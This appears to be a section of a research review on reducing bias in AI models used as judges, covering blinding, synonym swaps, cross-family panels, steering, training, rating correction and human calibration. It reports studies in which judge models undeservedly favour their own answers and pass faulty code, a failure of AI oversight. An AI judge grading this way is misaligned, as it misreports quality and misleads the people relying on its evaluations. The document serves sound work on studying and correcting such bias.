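Source labels are the easiest to deal with. A judge cannot respond to a label that isn't in its prompt, so blind evaluation removes the whole label effect, which reached 34 points in the literary study. Blinding has almost no downside, except where the source is good evidence for a claim the judge cannot check. The work itself may also contain a label, such as a signature, a file name or a phrase like "as a model made by OpenAI", so whoever runs the evaluation should look for those too.

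Hiding names can expose favouritism that the names had masked. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Koo and colleagues in which large models favoured their own answers more when the answers were anonymous than when real names appeared. Smaller models did the reverse. This is a weak argument for showing names, because names also let the producer's reputation influence the judgement.

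Placing work outside the judge's own turn can also reduce the bias. GPT-5 was better at telling its working code patches from its failing ones in a new conversation than in the reply that contained them. The evaluator only has to send one more request and copy the task's requirements into it. This doesn't change the wording of the work or correct any misunderstanding that the judge shares with the producer.

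### Replacing a few words

Wording is harder to hide, because the judge has to read it. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) tested whether small changes to the wording would stop judges from favouring their own text. Five open models, from Llama 3.1 8B to DeepSeek-V3, answered multiple-choice questions about long stories and magazine articles and gave a reason for each choice. The models then judged pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and dropped verdicts that changed with the order.

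DeepSeek-V3 picked its own answers in 73% of their comparisons, but they deserved to win 66%. The weaker models underrated their own answers. Judges were more likely to prefer their own wrong answers if they also identified those answers as their own in a separate test (correlation 0.63).

Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, then replaced two words of the judge's answer with synonyms. After this change, judges chose their own wrong answers less often. The table covers four judges that Mahbub and Feng added as a check. Its preference figures were calculated by subtraction from the published accuracy.

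| Judge | Prefers its own wrong answer | After the swap | Identifies its own answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 73.2% | 66.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 71.2% | 67.8% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 71.7% | 68.6% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 39.4% | 36.1% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

Favouritism usually accounts for less than half of a rate around 70%, so a fall of 3 to 7 points can matter more than its size suggests. Roytburg and colleagues applied their matched control to three judges on the same reading test. Llama 4 Scout chose its own wrong answers 35.3% of the time, only 6.5 points more than the control, and the two smaller judges chose theirs less often than the control. If the judges in the table are similar to Scout, swapping in two synonyms may remove a good part of the favouritism.

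Thirty annotators compared 500 answers before and after the swaps, without knowing which was which, and saw no difference in quality. The swaps changed verdicts much less when a judge compared two other models' answers.

Mahbub and Feng conclude that the swap works by making the answer harder to recognise. The table only partly supports this, since Mistral Small's preference for its own answers fell most, although it hardly ever identified them even before the swap. Familiarity could also explain the result. Mahbub and Feng chose this method because changing a few words in a model's own text tends to raise the text's perplexity for that model more than the same change does in other text. A judge that rewards familiar wording would then score its own altered answer lower, whether or not it had recognised the answer as its own.

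The remedy requires one extra request to a neutral model, and it can make a judge reject its own correct answers. Overall, accuracy rose for six of nine judges, by as much as 5.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. It fell by 2.8% for DeepSeek-V3, which had overrated its own answers and so seemed to need the remedy most.

A similar change worked on code. Two 70-billion-parameter Llama models judged their own programs against those of rival models, after Qwen3-Coder had rewritten the Llama programs in a different style. The researchers kept only rewrites that gave the same output as the original on the available tests. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly in 50% of cases after the rewriting, up from 39%, when its own program was wrong and GPT-4o's was right. Llama 3.1 70B stayed at 37%. Neither judge became less accurate against any of the six rivals, though the percentages suggest that each comparison covered a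 few dozen programs at most.

### Why fuller rewording made things worse

Changing two words helps, but removing every difference in style can make the bias worse. When Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words, self-recognition and undeserved self-preference both went up.

Their explanation is that the judge relied on content instead. Suppose a question asks why a character left home, and the judge's own answer would be money. Once both answers sound alike, the one that mentions money stands out as matching the judge's own, and the judge also treats it as correct. The paraphrasing may also have contributed by weakening arguments that the judge disagreed with. The human check focused on the synonym swaps, so it does not rule this out.

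To test whether style still mattered when it conflicted with content, the researchers paired the judge's chosen option with reasoning by the rival, and the rival's option with reasoning by the judge. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the rival's correct option when the explanation was in their own words. The two weaker judges became more likely to keep their own wrong option when the rival had argued for it. Both style and content therefore affect the verdict, and how much each matters depends on the judge.

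Rewording answers can reduce only the bias that comes from style, because disguising their content would remove what the judge is supposed to grade. When a judge's own errors about a subject lead it to the wrong answer, whoever runs the evaluation needs to supply a reference answer or find a judge that is accurate on the subject.

### A judge from another family

The most direct way to stop a model from favouring its own work is to have another model grade it. Mahbub and Feng recommend this, and it removes self-preference by definition.

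A replacement judge should be unrelated to every candidate, or the favouritism will shift to a different model. That can mean using a weaker judge, whose extra mistakes may do more harm than the original bias. It is also hard to confirm that two models are unrelated. Replacing the judge would not remove preferences that models share, such as those for lists or for work labelled as human.

### What a panel adds

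Averaging scores across a panel dilutes any one judge's bias. If one of three judges favours a model by 9 points and the others are neutral, the average favours it by 3. This works whenever the judges' preferences differ, and it explains why a panel of judges from five model families was much less lenient towards GPT-5's failed code than GPT-5 itself was.

Averaging does much less about mistakes that the judges share. If n judges make errors of equal variance, and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

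variance of one judge × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

A panel of independent judges with the same variance would have only

effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

members. With ρ at zero, ten judges count as ten. As n grows, the number approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 no panel can be worth more than two independent judges.

Four studies estimate the size of this loss. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used ten open models on 1,133 pairs from RewardBench, a test of judging ability. *SynthAVE* (2026) combined models and prompts to make 21 judges for labelling shop products. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used judges from seven model families and three datasets of questions about what a sentence implies. *RoPoLL* (2026) compared 13 judges on three collections of rated answers.

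| Study | Judges | Average correlation | Effective judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.33 to 0.44 (implied) | 2.0 to 2.5 |
| *RoPoLL* | 13 | 0.49 to 0.71 | 1.4 to 2.0 at most |

The last row may be too pessimistic. Its correlations appear to be between the judges' scores rather than their errors, and good judges' scores should agree when answers differ in quality.

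Using judges from different model families helps more than adding judges. In *SynthAVE*, judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. By the formula, three judges from one family are equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges, three from different families to about 1.8, and ten from different families to only 2.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* likewise found almost no benefit beyond five judges. Panels can still be worthwhile, since the *SynthAVE* panel outperformed each of its members.

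### When agreement is mistaken for accuracy

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ten judges who all agree supply about as much evidence as three or four independent ones. An evaluator who treats the ten votes as independent observations will therefore report far too much confidence. Judges can also be unanimous because they all missed the same fault.

Counting judges' votes differently can recover some of the lost accuracy. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, estimate how reliable each judge is and which judges tend to vote together. If three near-identical judges vote for one answer and two independent judges vote for another, an ordinary majority vote picks the first. A method that counts the three as little more than one vote may pick the second. Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe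 them?* reports a 9% to 14% gain in accuracy over a weighted majority vote.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports less hopeful results. Established vote-counting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between its panel and an independent one, even with access to the correct answers. The two results use different measures and data, so they don't directly conflict, but no method can recover information that none of the judges has.

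A panel that decides by majority vote can catch fewer faults than a single judge. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the National University of Singapore, describes 14 models that checked feedback on 366 faulty student programs. They recognised more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. If three such judges each caught 25% and erred independently, a majority would catch only 16%. Rejecting feedback when any one judge objects would catch 58%, but would also reject about 12% of the correct feedback. Correlated errors would lower the 58%, but an evaluator looking for serious faults should still not dismiss a single objection.

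### Reasoning before the verdict

Asking the judge to reason first is simple and often makes it more accurate. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench with reasoning mode on and off. In the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters, reasoning raised average accuracy by 10.5 points and used 1.8 times as much computing. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy by only 4.5 points and used eight times as much computing.

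Reasoning's effect on favouritism is less clear. In experiments by Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues, reasoning more than halved one Qwen model's rate of undeserved self-preference on mathematics. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control, the rate fell for some judges but tended to rise for Qwen models and, on MMLU, for judges overall. Reasoning can help a judge find its mistake, but it can also lead the judge to the same wrong answer again.

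Reasoning has a similarly mixed effect on bias from labels. Jayarao and colleagues told the judge that an answer came from Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert, and measured how often its verdict stayed the same. Reasoning raised this consistency from 86.5% to 96.6% on reasoning questions, where the judge can check the steps. Consistency fell from 85.7% to 83.7% on difficult chat questions, which leave more room for taste, and fell slightly on ordinary chat, so reasoning can't replace removing the label.

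### One criterion at a time

Yang and colleagues propose having the judge compare outputs on individual qualities separately instead of giving one overall verdict. They suggest that an overall verdict requires the judge to weigh too much at once, which makes it more likely to rely on a general impression. The change needs only a new prompt, though the judge has to write more. It reduced their measure of self-preference by 31.5% on average. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3.2's bias of 22.6 points would fall to about 15.

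The measure may exaggerate the improvement for some judges, because a judge that becomes less consistent also appears less biased. An evaluator should therefore check that the judge still ranks clearly unequal answers correctly.

Evaluators can still be lenient when they judge separate criteria, as Pombal and colleagues found in yes-or-no checks of code. But separate criteria can help for reasons unrelated to favouritism. On the safety questions in RewardBench, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 95% accuracy with a detailed rubric, compared with 88% when it reasoned without one.

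### Steering what happens inside the judge

Researchers with access to a model's internal activations can try to remove a bias there. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, studied seven biases in scoring, including the effect of putting "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" before an answer. They recorded three open judges' activations with and without each cue, using cases in which the cue had moved the score by at least two points out of ten. The typical difference gives a direction v, which they add to the judge's activations h at one layer:

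new h = h + αv

A positive α made judges score answers without the cue as if they had it. A negative α brought the scores of answers with an unfavourable cue back towards normal. Random changes of the same size had about a tenth of the effect, so the direction influences the score.

A simple predictor based on the same directions can help identify unfairly lowered scores. On three benchmarks that the researchers had not used to find the directions, it scored 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. A predictor that used only the text scored about 0.63.

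Finding a suitable steering strength (α) takes about 100 runs of the model for each bias, and outside evaluators cannot do it with closed models. Deleting a source label is easier than steering. Steering would be most useful for cues that are part of the text, but the seven biases tested did not include a model's preference for its own unlabelled outputs.

*Breaking the Mirror* (2025), an earlier paper by Roytburg and others, applied steering to self-preference. According to Mahbub and Feng, the steering also reversed roughly half of the verdicts in which a judge had correctly chosen its own answer. The exact share is uncertain because the percentages they quote appear to contain a misprint. Roytburg and colleagues later warned that a steering direction built from uncontrolled examples may capture the judge's uncertainty on hard questions instead of its favouritism.

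### Training on biased examples

Judges can also be trained to ignore a cue. Zhou and colleagues gave the worse of two answers a more appealing style, as they did to build their test set, JudgeBiasBench. They rewarded judges that write out verdicts for choosing the better answer, and trained reward models to score the better answer above the altered one. They report that this reduced bias in both types of judge while largely preserving their general ability.

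The training should help when a judge favors a producer's outputs for traits such as length or a confident tone. Self-preference is not among the 12 biases, but a developer could cover it by training a judge on its own wrong answers paired with correct ones from other models. The training set would also need pairs in which the judge's own answer is right, because otherwise the judge could succeed by always rejecting its own work.

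### Pulling the judges' scores together

Some remedies leave the judges alone and adjust their results. The method that Zhang and colleagues call UDA works on Elo ratings, which rank chess players and are also common for chatbots. After each comparison, a model's rating changes by

K × (result − expected result)

where a win counts as 1, and K sets how much one result matters. If two models have equal ratings, the expected result is 0.5, so with K at 32 the winner gains 16 points.

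For each comparison, UDA uses a small neural network to choose K and soften the result. The network receives numerical summaries of the two answers and of the judge's own answer to the same question, so it can learn to discount wins by answers that resemble the judge's. If it set K to 10 and the result to 0.7, the winner would gain only 2 points. The network learns without human labels, by moving each judge's ratings towards the average of all the judges.

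Zhang and colleagues trained the correction on 500 difficult requests, with ten models as both producers and judges, and tested it on 100 new requests. Before the correction, judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 21% below to 56% above the other judges' average. Afterwards, they ranged from 15% below to 4% above. The spread between judges' ratings fell by 63% overall.

Judges trained to agree will agree more, so these figures alone do not show that the ratings became fairer. The rise in the average judge's correlation with human rankings, from 0.65 to 0.81, is better evidence. But a plain average of ten judges also usually matches human rankings better than a typical single judge does, so the useful comparison is between UDA and that average.

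Moving judges' scores to their average reduces the total error only when some judges overrate a model and others underrate it. Suppose three judges' scores are off by +6, 0 and −3 points. Averaging leaves each with an error of 1, and the total error falls from 9 to 3. If the scores are instead off by +6, +2 and +1, averaging leaves each with an error of 3, and the total stays at 9. The best judge's error rises from 1 to 3, and the judges' new agreement hides the problem. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that UDA can reinforce a preference that most judges share, such as one for long answers.

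### Calibrating on a human-graded sample

Human grades provide a reference point that doesn't come from the AI judges. Suppose a judge scores 10,000 answers from each of two models, and model A comes from the judge's own family. People grade a random 100 answers from each model without knowing which model wrote them.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's average, all answers | 7.8 | 7.5 |
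| Judge minus human, graded sample | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| Corrected average | 7.2 | 7.4 |

The correction reverses the order. It has to be separate for each producer, because subtracting the same amount from both would leave A ahead.

However, a sample of 100 graded answers per model is too small to show which model is better. If the differences between judge and human scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error is 0.15 for each correction and about 0.21 for the gap between the models. The corrected lead of 0.2 points therefore has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.6. With 900 graded answers per model, the interval would narrow to roughly 0.06 to 0.34.

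This method corrects a model's average score regardless of what caused the bias, including undisclosed training. It doesn't correct individual verdicts, so it suits a leaderboard better than a system that picks one answer at a time. It also carries over any bias in the human grades. The human-graded sample has to come from the task at hand, because Norman and colleagues found that a judge's position among the 21 they tested could shift by as many as 14 places between benchmarks.

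### Replacing the judge, or giving it an answer

Tests, answer keys and proof checkers eliminate favouritism in whatever they cover, as long as they are independent of the models under test. The drawback is that they take work to write. A judge still has to assess clarity and tone, preferably in a separate score.

When a full check isn't possible, including a reference answer in the judge's prompt can help. In experiments by Jayarao and colleagues, reference answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy by about 6 points and required 1.4 times as much computing, but they made the smallest judge worse on ordinary chat. A model-written reference could also lead the judge to favour models that write like the reference's author, so a human-written one is safer for comparing producers.

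### Auditing the judge

In October 2026 Google published guidance on checking AI judges, which Lagonsin (2026) summarises in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* for the trade publication IT Brief. The guidance recommends running the judge several times on the same output to see whether its score changes, comparing its verdicts with experts' using a measure that corrects for chance, and using more than one judge, with at least two models and a separate evaluator for each criterion.

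Correcting for chance agreement matters most when bad outputs are rare. Suppose 90% of outputs are good, and a judge accepts 96% of the good ones and catches 25% of the bad ones. The judge agrees with experts 89% of the time, but its Cohen's kappa is only about 0.25.

Stable scores are a weaker sign of quality, since a judge with strong position bias can still give the same verdict on every run. As the guidance suggests, comparing two models can reveal that one has changed, but both can be wrong even when they agree.

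### An order of steps for an evaluation

1. Run tests or use an answer key wherever possible. This would have caught the failed code that GPT-5 passed.
2. Remove source labels and grade the work in a new conversation, which is cheap and closes the route through labels.
3. Choose two or three judges from families unrelated to the candidates. Beyond about five, the studies of correlated errors found little further gain.
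4. Show pairs in both orders and ask about one criterion at a time, the change that cut measured self-preference by about a third.
5. Have people grade a random sample from each producer. Correct each producer's average separately, and report how many bad outputs the judge missed. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, offer a tool from the research organisation RAND for assessing judges.
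6. If a judge must grade its own or a relative's work, run the matched control first. Then replace a few words and see whether its verdicts change.

The table sets the remedies against the three routes. "Untested" means that none of the studies above measured the effect.

| Remedy | Source label | Wording | Shared training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind evaluation in a new conversation | Removes it | No effect | No effect |
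| Replacing a few words | No effect | Reduces self-preference by 3 to 7 points in four judges | Leaves shared beliefs |
| Unrelated judge | No effect | Removes self-recognition, leaves a taste for similar styles | Reduces favour, if the models really are unrelated |
| Panel of several families | Leaves shared preferences | Dilutes individual tastes | Dilutes favour, leaves shared mistakes |
| Reasoning first | Mixed | Inconsistent | Leaves correlated errors |
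| Separate criteria | Untested | Reduces self-preference by about a third, cause unclear | Untested |
| Steering activations | Works on three open judges | Can reverse correct verdicts | Untested |
| Training on biased examples | Untested for producers | Reduces bias from style | Untested |
| UDA | Leaves shared preferences | Reduces differences between judges | Leaves shared mistakes |
| Human calibration | Corrects averages | Corrects averages | Corrects averages |
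| Tests and answer keys | Removes it for what they check | Removes it for what they check | Removes it, unless the key repeats the mistake |
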